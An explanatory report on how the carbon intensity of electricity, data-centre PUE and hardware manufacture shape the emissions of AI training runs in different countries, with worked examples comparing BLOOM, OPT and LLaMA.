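# How the carbon intensity of electricity makes AI training footprints differ between countries, and how the choice of location changes the share due to hardware manufacture

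## What makes up the carbon footprint of a training run

The carbon footprint of an AI training run is the greenhouse gas emissions it causes. Part comes from power plants generating the run's electricity, and the rest from factories making the chips and servers. The data centre's location barely affects the manufacturing part, but it heavily affects the electricity part, because some countries burn coal for most of their power and others burn almost no fossil fuel.

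### Machines, hours and kilowatt-hours

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. It acquires its abilities during training, when a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts a huge body of text, images or sound well. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do the arithmetic. Engineers first designed these chips for graphics and video, and later found that they also excel at AI work (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026, *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*).

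A large training run uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs at once in a data centre for weeks or months. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 127 servers in Paris on which the French laboratory Kyutai developed its speech model Moshi. Each server holds eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, two CPUs and 32 memory modules, and can draw 10.2 kilowatts. Training the French language model Lucie 7B took about three months, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026). The research group Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and it sees economic reasons not to go beyond about nine months.

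The computing in a training run is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. Training Lucie 7B took 574,564 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 270 GPUs running continuously for three months. GPU-hours don't measure energy use, because a GPU waiting for data adds as many GPU-hours as one at full load but draws much less power.

A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours.

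Data centres also use electricity for things other than computing, mainly cooling and power conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Lucie 7B was trained on the H100 section of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. That section uses 8,512 megawatt-hours a year for computing and storage, and its share of cooling and power conditioning adds 1,787 megawatt-hours, giving a PUE of 1.21.

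Most data centers have a higher PUE than Jean Zay. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.52 across facilities in its 2026 survey, or 1.36 when weighted by size. New large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. Large training runs tend to happen in large, modern data centers, so a PUE between 1.2 and 1.3 is a sensible default for them.

### Why a kilowatt-hour is dirtier in some places

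Analysts measure emissions in grams or tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that covers other greenhouse gases as well as carbon dioxide. These include methane, which escapes from gas wells and pipelines, and fluorinated gases, which chip factories release. Analysts convert each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, usually over 100 years, and add up the results.

The carbon intensity of electricity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour (g/kWh). It differs between grids because their power plants differ. Coal and gas plants release CO2 when they burn fuel. Nuclear reactors, dams, wind turbines and solar panels burn no fossil fuel, but mining uranium, pouring concrete and making panels still emit a little greenhouse gas. A life-cycle value includes these emissions as well. NLR's *Life Cycle Emissions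 Factors for Electricity Generation Technologies*, a dataset from a US national laboratory, divides life-cycle emissions into one-time emissions before a plant opens, continuing emissions while it runs (from burning fuel and from other sources), and one-time emissions after it closes.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has published a life-cycle assessment of the main electricity generation technologies across twelve world regions. The table lists its emission ranges, as reproduced by the investment firm Nucleation Capital, with a typical value beside each. For coal, gas, nuclear and wind, the typical value is the rounded midpoint of the UNECE range. For hydropower and solar, where the ranges are very wide, it is the factor in *Data Methodology*, the energy think tank Ember's guide to its widely used electricity statistics.

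| Source of electricity | Typical life-cycle value (g/kWh) | UNECE range (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 920 | 751–1,095 |
| Gas (combined cycle) | 460 | 403–513 |
| Solar panels | 48 | 8–83 |
| Hydropower | 24 | 6–147 |
| Wind (onshore) | 12 | 7.8–16 |
| Nuclear | 6 | 5.1–6.4 |

The gap between fossil fuels and all other sources is much less open to dispute than the typical values are. Even the highest-emitting hydropower in the assessment, at 147 g/kWh, emits little more than a third as much as the lowest-emitting gas plant.

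A grid's carbon intensity is the average of these values, weighted by how much electricity each source supplies. Ember uses essentially this method, with separate coal and gas factors for different countries. A hypothetical grid with 60% coal, 20% gas and 20% wind would emit about 646 g/kWh, most of it from coal. One with 65% nuclear, 20% hydropower, 10% wind and 5% gas would emit about 33 g/kWh. Gas causes 70% of the emissions in this second mix, so a small change in gas use can greatly change a clean grid's carbon intensity. Real national averages cover about the same range, from roughly 35 g/kWh in Sweden to just over 600 in Poland.

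### The formula

With these quantities in hand, the footprint of a run is

**footprint = (electricity of the computing equipment × PUE × carbon intensity) + assigned embodied emissions**

The product in brackets gives the operational emissions, which come from the electricity. One gigawatt-hour at 1 g/kWh produces exactly one tonne of emissions. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025), a review of measurement methods, gives this product as the general way to calculate operational emissions. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware, and a run's share of them is proportional to its use of the machines. *Green500* (Richart, Paolini and colleagues, 2026) adds operational and embodied emissions in the same way for Kuma, a cluster at the Swiss university EPFL.

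Kim and colleagues warn that the calculation is a little less simple than it looks, because the result depends on what counts as computing equipment. According to Rottenberg and colleagues, the usual estimate multiplies GPU-hours by the power of the GPU alone. Software tools often add the CPUs and memory but leave out storage and networking. Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023) justify this omission in *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* on the ground that storage and networking draw little power during an AI task. That may have held for the small servers in their tests, but López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate that in a modern H100 server, fans, network cards and other parts outside the GPUs, CPUs and memory account for about 40% of the power.

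If a team moves a training run to another country and changes nothing else, the computing equipment needs the same amount of electricity, since the same chips do the same arithmetic. The embodied emissions also stay the same, because they occurred when the hardware was made. Keeping servers for longer can spread those emissions over more runs, but that depends on the operator rather than the country. PUE may change, because it depends on the building. Going from the average facility's PUE of 1.52 to a good 1.2 cuts operational emissions by about a fifth, whereas carbon intensity can fall by more than nine tenths. Richart and colleagues also identify carbon intensity as the main driver of a cluster's carbon efficiency, and later comparisons between countries need to vary only this term.

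The best power setting for a job can also depend on the grid. They limited the power of each GPU in Kuma and ran a standard benchmark at each setting. A cap of 450 watts, down from 700, gave the best energy efficiency, reducing performance by 11% and energy use by 20%. But a slower job occupies the hardware for longer, so it is responsible for a larger share of the emissions from manufacturing it. On the Swiss grid, at 57 g/kWh, the best cap for carbon was therefore 500 watts. When they assumed a grid at 400 g/kWh, electricity made up so much more of the footprint that carbon efficiency closely followed energy efficiency. The effect is minor compared with a tenfold difference in carbon intensity, and a first estimate can ignore it.

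### An example run

To make comparisons easier to follow, this report uses a hypothetical run of 1 million H100 GPU-hours that consumes 1.6 GWh of electricity, including overheads. This is equivalent to 2,000 GPUs running for three weeks with a total power draw of 3.2 megawatts. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report a similar figure of about 1.05 million H100 GPU-hours for the main training stage of the larger Olmo 3 model, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. The largest commercial runs are bigger. Rottenberg and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.2 GWh for GPT-4, released in 2023.

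The 1.6 GWh follows from López-Rauhut and colleagues' figures for Moshi. They assume that each GPU draws 95% of its rated 700 watts, or 665 watts. Its share of the server's ordinary processors adds 4 watts, memory 16, and the rest of the server 471, for a total of 1,156 watts per GPU. Storage, management and networking across the cluster raise this by 11%, to about 1.28 kilowatts. A PUE of 1.25 then brings it to 1.6 kilowatts, or 1.6 kWh for every GPU-hour. Because the 1.6 GWh already includes the PUE, multiplying it by carbon intensity alone gives the emissions from electricity.

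Other H100 clusters come out lower:

| Source | How the figure arises | PUE | kWh per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| López-Rauhut and colleagues | Rated power and estimated utilisation | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| Morrison and colleagues | Measured GPU power, times 1.74 for other equipment | 1.2 | 1.36 |
| Richart and colleagues | Metered benchmark at full power, times PUE | 1.3 | 1.19 |
| Léobet and colleagues | Monitored use, scaled to a year | 1.21 | 0.90 |

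Much of the gap probably comes from those 471 watts. López-Rauhut and colleagues had no power measurements, so they took the maximum draw of the whole server, subtracted the draw of the GPUs, processors and memory, and assumed that the remainder was constant, which is rarely true of servers. Jean Zay's figure is presumably also low because it averages over many users' jobs, not all of which use the GPUs heavily.

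The figure of 1.6 kWh per GPU-hour is a high estimate. At Jean Zay's rate, the example run would need only 0.9 GWh. Lower electricity use raises manufacturing's share of the total footprint, but it does not change how operational emissions compare between countries, because the same rate applies to each. A meter reading is preferable to the 1.6 estimate where one is available.

### Where the count stops

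The footprint here covers training a model but not its later use, which is substantial for a popular product. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that answering users' requests may take more than 90% of a large language model's computing over its lifetime. Those requests may also run in other data centres, on other grids, so their emissions need a separate calculation.

Experiments and failed runs can use more compute than the final run. Development work took 82% of the GPU-hours behind the Olmo 3 models, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up only 10 to 23% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If this extra work happens on the same machines at the same site, it increases operational and embodied emissions by the same proportion.

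## Choosing the carbon intensity figure for a training site

Published figures for the carbon intensity of the same grid can differ by a factor of two. For France in 2024, the grid operator RTE gives 21.7 g/kWh and Ember gives 41. Both are correct, but they count different emissions. Before calculating a footprint, an analyst has to settle what area the figure should cover, which usually makes the biggest difference, as well as whether it includes imported electricity, whether it counts only direct emissions from power plants or those from their whole life cycle, and what period it averages over.

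### Country or region

National yearly averages are the easiest values to find, and for a small country with a well-connected grid they are often good enough. These are Ember's for 2024:

| Country | Carbon intensity of electricity, 2024 (g/kWh) |
|---|---|
| Sweden | 35 |
| France | 41 |
| United States | 384 |
| Australia | 554 |
| China | 555 |
| Poland | 612 |

All six figures come from one source, Ember, so they suit a comparison between countries. Ember takes the emission factors behind them from the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science. It adds a new year of data every spring, so there may be newer values to check before using the table.

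In a large country, the carbon intensity at a particular site can differ greatly from the national average. Regional grids exchange only part of their electricity, so a data centre in a coal region runs mostly on coal even if another region has plenty of hydropower. Google Maps Mania's *Mapping the Carbon Footprint of the Global Grid* (2026) gives August 2025 values of 25 g/kWh for France and 688 g/kWh for Missouri, taken from Electricity Maps, a service that tracks grids in near real time. Missouri's value is 1.8 times Ember's average for the United States. It covers only one month, and the two services may calculate carbon intensity differently, but an estimate for a Missouri site based on the national average could easily be 40% too low.

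A national average can also overstate a site's carbon intensity. According to Next 10's *California data center emissions tripled from 2019 to 2023*, California's average carbon intensity in 2019 was just under half the national one. The split is even sharper in Canada, where Quebec gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower and Alberta gets most of its from gas. Typical values are 24 g/kWh for hydropower and 460 g/kWh for gas, so a Canadian average would be too high for Quebec and too low for Alberta.

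State and provincial borders are only a rough guide to where electricity flows. In the United States, a better unit is the area of a balancing authority, an organisation that continuously balances supply and demand across one part of the grid. Some of these areas cover several states. If the state is the only public information about a site's location, the state's figure is still much better than the country's.

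### The Harvard study of US data centres

A Harvard-led team has applied regional carbon intensity figures to 403 hyperscale data centres, the largest class of facility and the one in which companies train large language models. The study appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, and Dominici (2026), a member of the team, describes the method in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*. No public list of such sites existed, so the team compiled one and checked every entry against satellite images. They then estimated each site's electricity use from May 2024 to April 2025, modelling a range of scenarios because they could not observe how hard the machines were running. Finally, they assigned CO2 emissions to each site according to the mix of power plants in its regional grid, using data from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

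The sites used 68 to 99 terawatt-hours (thousand gigawatt-hours) over the year, or about 1.8% of US electricity. Their emissions were about 25.7 million tonnes of CO2, with a range of 21 to 31 million. Natural gas supplied 38% of the electricity and coal 15%.

EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026) gives the study's central estimate of electricity use as 82 terawatt-hours. Dividing the 25.7 million metric tons by this gives about 313 g/kWh. The low ends of the emissions and electricity ranges give 309 g/kWh, and the high ends give 313. The study's main uncertainty, how busy the data centres are, has little effect on the carbon intensity because emissions rise in proportion to electricity use.

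An earlier version of the work appeared in February 2026 as a preprint by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*. It estimated emissions of more than 52 million tonnes from about 94 terawatt-hours of electricity, and a carbon intensity 52% above the US average of 369 g/kWh. The 52% figure is now out of date, because the published totals replace those numbers and imply a carbon intensity about 15% below the same average.

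The preprint's carbon intensity, which works out at about 560 g/kWh, was hard to reconcile with its own fuel mix anyway. Fossil fuels supplied just under 60% of the electricity in that version. If all of that share had come from coal, at the typical 920 g/kWh, the average would have been around 550 g/kWh. Any gas in the mix would have lowered it further, and gas was the largest source of electricity in the published study. This check takes a minute and works for any grid whose fuel mix is public.

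The published study also shows that states whose data centres use more electricity don't always emit more carbon. Virginia, with 142 of the sites, used about 21 terawatt-hours, followed by Oregon with 11, Ohio with 9 and Iowa with 7. But *Largest data centers in US emit as much carbon as Denmark* (Walker, 2026) lists Virginia, Iowa and Ohio as the states behind half of the emissions. Oregon's data centres used more electricity than Ohio's or Iowa's but emitted much less, because the state relies less on fossil fuels. Dominici adds that electricity in Wyoming was more than twice as carbon-intensive as in Oregon. About a quarter of the sites' demand was in grid regions with a carbon intensity above the national average, which is consistent with the sites' overall carbon intensity being somewhat below that average.

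The 313 g/kWh figure isn't directly comparable with Ember's 384 for the United States, because it covers only CO2 from power plants, while Ember's also includes methane leaks and other emissions further up the supply chain. It is also an average for each region's existing electricity mix, so it doesn't measure how much emissions would rise if a company added a new data centre (the marginal emissions).

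### Imports and grid losses

A country's generation mix covers the electricity its power plants produce, while its consumption mix covers the electricity its customers use, including imports and excluding exports. A data centre is a customer, so in principle the consumption mix is the right one to use.

In France, choosing between the carbon intensity of generation and that of consumption makes almost no difference. RTE puts them at 19.6 and 20.0 g/kWh respectively for 2025. France was a net exporter almost 99% of the time, so very little foreign electricity reached French customers.

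Whether the figure includes imports matters much more for a clean country with dirty neighbours. Suppose a country generates electricity at 50 g/kWh but buys 30% of its supply from a neighbour at 600 g/kWh. Its consumption figure is then 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 600 = 215 g/kWh, more than four times its generation figure. Switzerland may be a milder, real example. Its own plants are nearly all hydroelectric or nuclear, and Ember's generation figure for 2023 was 35 g/kWh, while Richart and colleagues used 57 g/kWh for the Swiss cluster Kuma. Imports in winter, when the rivers run low, would raise the figure, but other differences in method could do the same.

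Ember's values describe the mix of electricity generated within a country and exclude imports, according to Climatiq's *Electricity supplied from grid*, an entry in a commercial database of emission factors. Ember also publishes each country's net imports, which give a rough way to tell whether this is a problem. If net imports are a few percent of demand, the generation figure will usually do. This test can miss a country that exports all summer and imports all winter, because its net imports can be near zero while it still uses a good deal of foreign coal power.

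Some electricity is also lost as heat in power lines and transformers on its way to the data centre, so power plants must generate more than the site's meter records. According to Climatiq, Ember's factor does not include these losses. The International Energy Agency publishes separate adjustments for losses and electricity trade that users can apply to its basic emission factors. Where only the loss rate is available, dividing the carbon intensity by one minus that rate gives nearly the same result. With losses of 6%, the US average of 384 g/kWh becomes about 409. Large data centres often connect to high-voltage lines and so avoid local distribution losses, so a first estimate can reasonably omit this correction.

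### Direct or life-cycle factors

A direct emission factor counts only the gases a power plant emits while generating, unlike the life-cycle values given earlier. LowCarbonPower, a website on clean electricity, reproduces the IPCC's direct factors of 760 g/kWh for an average coal plant, 370 for gas, and zero for nuclear, hydropower, wind and solar.

Direct factors make clean grids look cleaner than they are. The two hypothetical grids from the previous section show by how much:

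| Grid | Direct (g/kWh) | Life-cycle (g/kWh) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% coal, 20% gas, 20% wind | 530 | 646 | 22% |
| 65% nuclear, 20% hydropower, 10% wind, 5% gas | 19 | 33 | 78% |

Switching from direct to life-cycle factors raises the coal-heavy grid's carbon intensity more in absolute terms, but it raises the clean grid's far more in proportion, because the direct method counts 95% of the clean grid's electricity as zero-emission. The coal-heavy grid's carbon intensity is therefore 29 times the clean grid's with direct factors and 20 times with life-cycle factors. Part of the increase is due to the two sets of factors coming from different studies.

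Life-cycle factors are better for a training footprint that includes hardware, because it would be inconsistent to count emissions from making GPUs but not from making wind turbines. They also avoid understating electricity emissions on a clean grid, where these can be about as large as the hardware emissions.

A comparison between sites needs the same kind of carbon intensity factor for every site. For 2024, dividing Ember's life-cycle figure for Poland by RTE's direct figure for France gives a ratio of 28, whereas using Ember's figures for both countries gives 15.

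### Why RTE and Ember disagree about France

RTE's headline figure is about half of Ember's. RTE's counts only direct emissions, while Ember's counts life-cycle emissions, and Our World in Data republishes Ember's series as *Lifecycle carbon intensity of electricity generation*. This difference in scope accounts for less than half of the gap.

RTE also calculates life-cycle emissions for French generation, which were 16.2 million tonnes in 2024, compared with 11.7 million tonnes of direct emissions. Scaling the direct intensity of 21.7 g/kWh by the same ratio gives a life-cycle intensity of about 30 g/kWh. For 2025, RTE publishes both intensities, 19.6 g/kWh direct and 29.0 g/kWh life-cycle.

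| French generation, 2024 | g/kWh |
|---|---|
| RTE, direct | 21.7 |
| RTE, life-cycle (from its totals) | about 30 |
| Ember, life-cycle | 41 |

Counting life-cycle rather than direct emissions accounts for about 8 g/kWh of the 19 g/kWh difference between the RTE and Ember figures. Imports and grid losses can't explain the other 11 g/kWh, because Ember's figure excludes both and RTE's also covers only domestic generation.

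The two organisations probably differ mainly because they assign different life-cycle factors to the same kind of plant. RTE uses 6 g/kWh for hydropower, and Ember uses 24. Hydropower supplied about 10% of French electricity in 2023, so this alone adds nearly 2 g/kWh to Ember's average. RTE uses 7 g/kWh for nuclear power, which supplies about two-thirds of French electricity, so each gram that another method adds to this factor raises the national average by about two-thirds of a gram. Gas may also contribute, because estimates of methane leakage vary, as may wood and biogas, because methods differ over how much of the CO2 from burning them to count. It is not clear how the remaining 9 g/kWh divides among these sources.

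Coal-heavy Poland's carbon intensity is more than ten times France's, whether the French figure is 22, 30 or 41 g/kWh. The choice of figure matters for an estimate within France, because using Ember's value instead of RTE's headline number nearly doubles the estimated operational emissions of every run there and so lowers the embodied share. Ember's value is more practical for international comparisons, but for a run in France alone, RTE's life-cycle figure has the advantage of coming from the grid operator.

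### Which year

The right figure is the one for the year in which the training took place, because grids change faster than many people expect. The carbon intensity of clean grids changes fastest in relative terms, since a small share of fossil generation can cause most of their emissions. In France in 2025, fossil fuels supplied less than 4% of the electricity but caused 63% of its life-cycle emissions.

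*European Countries With the Lowest Electricity Emissions*, a blog post that draws on Ember's data, lists France at 56 g/kWh and Sweden at 41 for 2023. A year later Ember's values were 41 and 35. The fall in France mostly reflected lower emissions from power generation. RTE reports that direct emissions from French generation dropped from 15.8 million tonnes in 2023 to 11.7 million in 2024 and 10.9 million in 2025. They had already fallen by almost a third between 2022 and 2023, as nuclear output recovered from the energy crisis. A 2022 value would therefore be too high for a training run in 2025, even though France had hardly changed its power plants.

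Figures from two editions of a dataset can also differ partly because the factors were revised, so a fair comparison over time uses figures for both years from the same edition.

For a recent training run, the carbon intensity figure for the year of the run may not be available yet. Our World in Data last updated its copy of Ember's series in April 2026 and expects the next update in April 2027. The IEA's factors lag further behind, with an edition that covers 1990 to 2023. The usual practice is to use the latest year available, state which year it is, and correct the estimate later. The correction will probably be small for a large grid whose carbon intensity changes slowly, but it could easily be a fifth for France or Sweden.

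### Hours and seasons

Carbon intensity also varies within a year. Solar panels produce no power at night, wind output changes with the weather, and grid operators run more gas and coal plants when demand peaks. The exact way to calculate a run's emissions is to multiply each hour's electricity use by that hour's carbon intensity and add up the results.

RTE's hourly data for France show how far carbon intensity can depart from the yearly average. In 2025 the direct carbon intensity was below 15 g/kWh almost half the time. RTE regards this as a level the system can hardly go below, because the remaining emissions come from waste incinerators and from plants that produce heat for industry and district heating, with electricity as a by-product. The highest hourly value for consumption was 58 g/kWh, nearly three times the yearly average of 20.0. In 2023 the hourly value exceeded 100 g/kWh about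 3% of the time. The peaks come mainly in winter, when electric heating drives up demand.

Most large training runs go on day and night for weeks, so they use electricity from both low-carbon and high-carbon hours. A run that draws steady power for a whole year ends up close to the yearly average. A three-week run in January may not, so the average for those weeks is a better choice. Hourly values are mainly useful for short jobs and for teams that can pause their work. For example, a hypothetical grid with a lot of solar power might emit 100 g/kWh for eight hours a day and 400 g/kWh for the other sixteen. A continuous run would average 300 g/kWh, and one that trains only in the sunny hours would average 100 g/kWh. However, the second run would take three times as long on the same machines and leave them idle for most of the day, which few owners of expensive GPUs would accept.

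Good hourly data are not available everywhere. The IEA says experts favour timely emission factors where high-quality real-time data exist, but warns that its own real-time tracker may miss some of a country's generation. If the missing plants are mostly small solar installations, the hourly figure will be too high in the daytime. A complete yearly average is then safer for a long training run.

### Power plants at the site

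All of these choices assume that the electricity comes from the grid. Some AI data centres generate part or all of their own, usually with gas turbines, because they can install turbines faster than the local utility can build a connection. The grid average is wrong for the electricity they generate themselves.

xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company trains its Grok models, is a well-known case. The company installed gas turbines there in 2024, before the site had a grid connection large enough for all its GPUs. The regional grid gets a large part of its electricity from nuclear reactors, so the grid average makes the turbine-powered part of the training look cleaner than it was.

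Walker describes "islanded" power plants, which have no connection to the grid and which companies build solely to supply data centres. Walker reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has allowed them as a way around limits on pollution. The state's or country's carbon intensity is irrelevant for a data centre that runs entirely on such a plant.

The carbon intensity can instead be estimated from the turbine's efficiency. Burning natural gas releases about 200 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of heat. A large combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat from its gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. It turns well over half of the gas's heat into electricity and emits around 350 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The smaller gas turbines that companies can deliver quickly often lack the steam turbine. A turbine with an efficiency of 35% emits about 570 g/kWh, not counting any methane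 that leaks from wells and pipelines.

Many sites use both turbines and the grid. A site's carbon intensity is then the average of the two, weighted by the electricity each supplies. If turbines at 570 g/kWh provide 60% of a site's electricity and a grid at 300 g/kWh provides the rest, the site's carbon intensity is 0.6 × 570 + 0.4 × 300 = 462 g/kWh. The weights must be based on kilowatt-hours rather than capacity, because a site may have permission for hundreds of megawatts of turbines but run them only when the grid is short of power, so that they barely change the result.

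Whether on-site gas turbines make a site dirtier depends on the local grid. At 570 g/kWh plus leaks, they would roughly match Missouri's grid in August 2025. In France they would multiply the carbon intensity by about fourteen, and a training run there would lose nearly all the benefit of its location. A contract with a distant wind farm can lower a company's market-based emissions, which are based on the electricity it buys, but it doesn't reduce the gas burned on site.

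## Comparing the electricity emissions of one training run across countries

The example run needs 1.6 GWh wherever it takes place, so multiplying a country's carbon intensity by 1.6 gives the run's operational emissions there in tonnes. With Ember's averages for 2024, the results range from 56 tonnes in Sweden to 979 in Poland:

| Country | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Operational emissions (tonnes) | Relative to Sweden |
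|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 35 | 56 | 1.0 |
| France | 41 | 66 | 1.2 |
| United States | 384 | 614 | 11.0 |
| Australia | 554 | 886 | 15.8 |
| China | 555 | 888 | 15.9 |
| Poland | 612 | 979 | 17.5 |

Some countries have more carbon-intensive electricity than Poland. *Context Is Not Free* (2026), a paper on routing chatbot requests between data centres, lists Ember's 2024 average carbon intensities for 21 countries and areas. India's is the highest on the list, at 705 g/kWh, and the example run would emit 1,128 tonnes there.

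The last column depends only on the grids' carbon intensities. Poland's total is 17.5 times Sweden's because its grid emits 612 grams per kWh and Sweden's emits 35. At Jean Zay's lower rate of 0.9 kWh per GPU-hour, the run would emit 32 tonnes in Sweden and 551 in Poland, which is the same ratio. Countries can therefore be compared using public carbon intensities even when a run's electricity use is unpublished, as it often is. The tonnes saved do depend on the run's electricity use. Moving it from Poland to Sweden saves 923 tonnes at 1.6 GWh and 519 tonnes at 0.9 GWh.

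The table can't reliably rank countries with similar emissions. With RTE's life-cycle figure of about 30 g/kWh, the French run would emit 48 tonnes, less than the Swedish one, so France and Sweden are effectively tied. The order of China and Poland is also uncertain, because a run in China would use one region's electricity rather than the national mix. These uncertainties are far too small to close the gap between the two cleanest countries and the other four.

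### When the building or the hardware differs

The ratio of emissions equals the ratio of carbon intensities only if the run needs the same amount of electricity at both sites. If the computing equipment is identical but the overheads differ, PUE comes in as a second factor:

**emissions at A ÷ emissions at B = (carbon intensity at A ÷ carbon intensity at B) × (PUE at A ÷ PUE at B)**

PUE varies partly because of climate. In a cold place, outside air or water can carry away the heat for much of the year, while a data centre in a hot, humid city has to run chillers. The Swiss supercomputer Alps, for example, uses lake water for cooling, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open language model trained on it.

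A data centre's building can affect emissions as much as the local climate does. *Green AI Carbon Optimizer* (Chen, Gao and Zou, 2026) compares cloud regions, the places where companies such as Amazon and Google rent out computing. It lists a PUE of 1.30 for Amazon's Tokyo region and 1.13 for Google's. The two regions have the same grid and weather, but the higher PUE means that a job emits 15% more in Amazon's.

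PUE ranges from 1.10 to 1.35 across the ten regions listed. The example run's computing equipment uses 1.28 GWh, which brings the total to 1.6 GWh at a PUE of 1.25. The run would emit 49 tonnes in Sweden with a PUE of 1.10 and 1,058 tonnes in Poland with a PUE of 1.35, a ratio of 21. If the two PUEs were swapped, the ratio would be 14.

When two grids have similar carbon intensities, PUE can determine which site emits less. A French site with a PUE of 1.10 would emit 58 tonnes and a Swedish one with a PUE of 1.35 would emit 60, reversing their order in the table. Chen and colleagues assume a carbon intensity about 20% lower in Singapore than in Tokyo, but Amazon's Singapore region has the highest PUE of the ten, so its emissions are only 4% below those of Google's Tokyo region.

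A cloud region may not have the newest chips, and a change of hardware can affect training emissions more than a change of location. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, estimated training emissions for 5,227 models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For the same amount of computing on the same grid, models trained on the H100 and closely related chips had about 56% lower emissions than those trained on the previous generation, the A100. By that estimate, switching from H100s to A100s would more than cancel out the benefit of moving to a grid with half the carbon intensity.

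### BLOOM, OPT and LLaMA

Location can also change which of two models looks cleaner. BLOOM and OPT are language models of nearly the same size, with 176 and 175 billion parameters. An international research collaboration trained BLOOM on Jean Zay in France, and Meta trained OPT on a more carbon-intensive grid. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced Meta's next family of models, calculate the emissions of both in two ways:

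| | BLOOM | OPT |
|---|---|---|
| A100 GPU-hours | 1,082,880 | 809,472 |
| Electricity (MWh) | 475 | 356 |
| Carbon intensity of its own grid (g/kWh) | 57 | 231 |
| Emissions on its own grid (tonnes) | 27 | 82 |
| Emissions at 385 g/kWh (tonnes) | 183 | 137 |

At the carbon intensity of the grid where each model was trained, OPT emits three times as much as BLOOM. At a common 385 g/kWh, which Touvron and colleagues use as the US average, BLOOM emits a third more than OPT. They calculate electricity use by multiplying GPU-hours by 400 watts, the A100's rated power, and by a PUE of 1.1. For OPT this gives 356 MWh, which produces 82 tonnes at its own grid's 231 g/kWh and 137 tonnes at 385 g/kWh. The same steps reproduce BLOOM's figures to within rounding.

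BLOOM used 1.34 times as much electricity as OPT, but OPT emitted more because its grid was 4.05 times as carbon-intensive. In general, the run that uses less electricity emits more whenever its grid's carbon intensity is higher by a larger factor than its electricity use is lower.

*BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model itself, reports slightly different figures of 433 MWh and 25 tonnes for BLOOM, and 324 MWh and 70 tonnes for OPT. Its electricity figures are the ones above before multiplying by the PUE of 1.1. At 231 g/kWh, OPT's 324 MWh would produce 75 tonnes rather than 70, but the ranking would not change. These figures exclude hardware manufacture and the cluster's idle consumption, which bring the paper's total for BLOOM to about 81 tonnes.

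Both rankings are valid. The ranking based on each run's actual grid compares the emissions the training caused, excluding those from manufacturing the hardware. Using a common carbon intensity instead ranks the runs by how much electricity they needed, which is a better guide to how efficient the training was.

It is easy to mix the two by mistake when comparing published figures. LLaMA-65B, the largest model in the LLaMA paper, used a little less electricity than BLOOM (449 MWh against 475 on the same method) and would have emitted about 26 tonnes on BLOOM's grid. But the LLaMA paper reports 173 tonnes, also at 385 g/kWh, which is seven times the 25 tonnes in BLOOM's own paper. Touvron and colleagues deliberately left the real location out of their calculation, so 173 tonnes doesn't measure what LLaMA-65B actually emitted.

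A wrong assumption about the training location similarly distorts an estimate. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates BLOOM's footprint at 220 tonnes, compared with published values of 50 to 80, and attributes the difference to its assumptions about the training location and electricity mix.

### How much of the variation comes from the grid

*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, a literature review by Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), calls the location of data centres a "first-order environmental variable" because the same workload can emit over ten times as much on one grid as on another. This is right for a fixed workload, but it doesn't mean that the grid explains most of the difference in emissions between models.

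Logarithms help to separate the two claims, because they turn the multiplication in the formula into an addition:

**log(emissions) = log(electricity) + log(carbon intensity)**

In base-10 logarithms, a difference of 1 means a factor of ten. Electricity here includes overheads, so PUE needs no separate term. The electricity term is constant for a fixed run, so all of the variation between countries comes from carbon intensity. The logarithm of carbon intensity is 1.24 higher in Poland than in Sweden, which is a factor of 17.5.

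Two different training runs can differ in both electricity use and the carbon intensity of the grid. OPT's emissions on its own grid are 0.48 higher than BLOOM's on this scale. Its more carbon-intensive grid adds 0.61 and its lower electricity use subtracts 0.13, so the grid has the larger effect. This is typically the case for models that took a similar amount of computing to train.

Electricity use varies far more across the whole field. Training the smallest LLaMA model took 36 MWh, while Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 310 GWh, about 8,600 times as much. That is a difference of 3.9 on the logarithmic scale, three times the distance between Sweden and Poland. On Swedish electricity, training Grok 4 would still have caused nearly 11,000 tonnes of emissions, eleven times as much as the example run in Poland.

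The choice of model also affects emissions more than the choice of national grid when models are used rather than trained. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, finds that emissions vary by a factor of at least 500 between models and 17 between grids.

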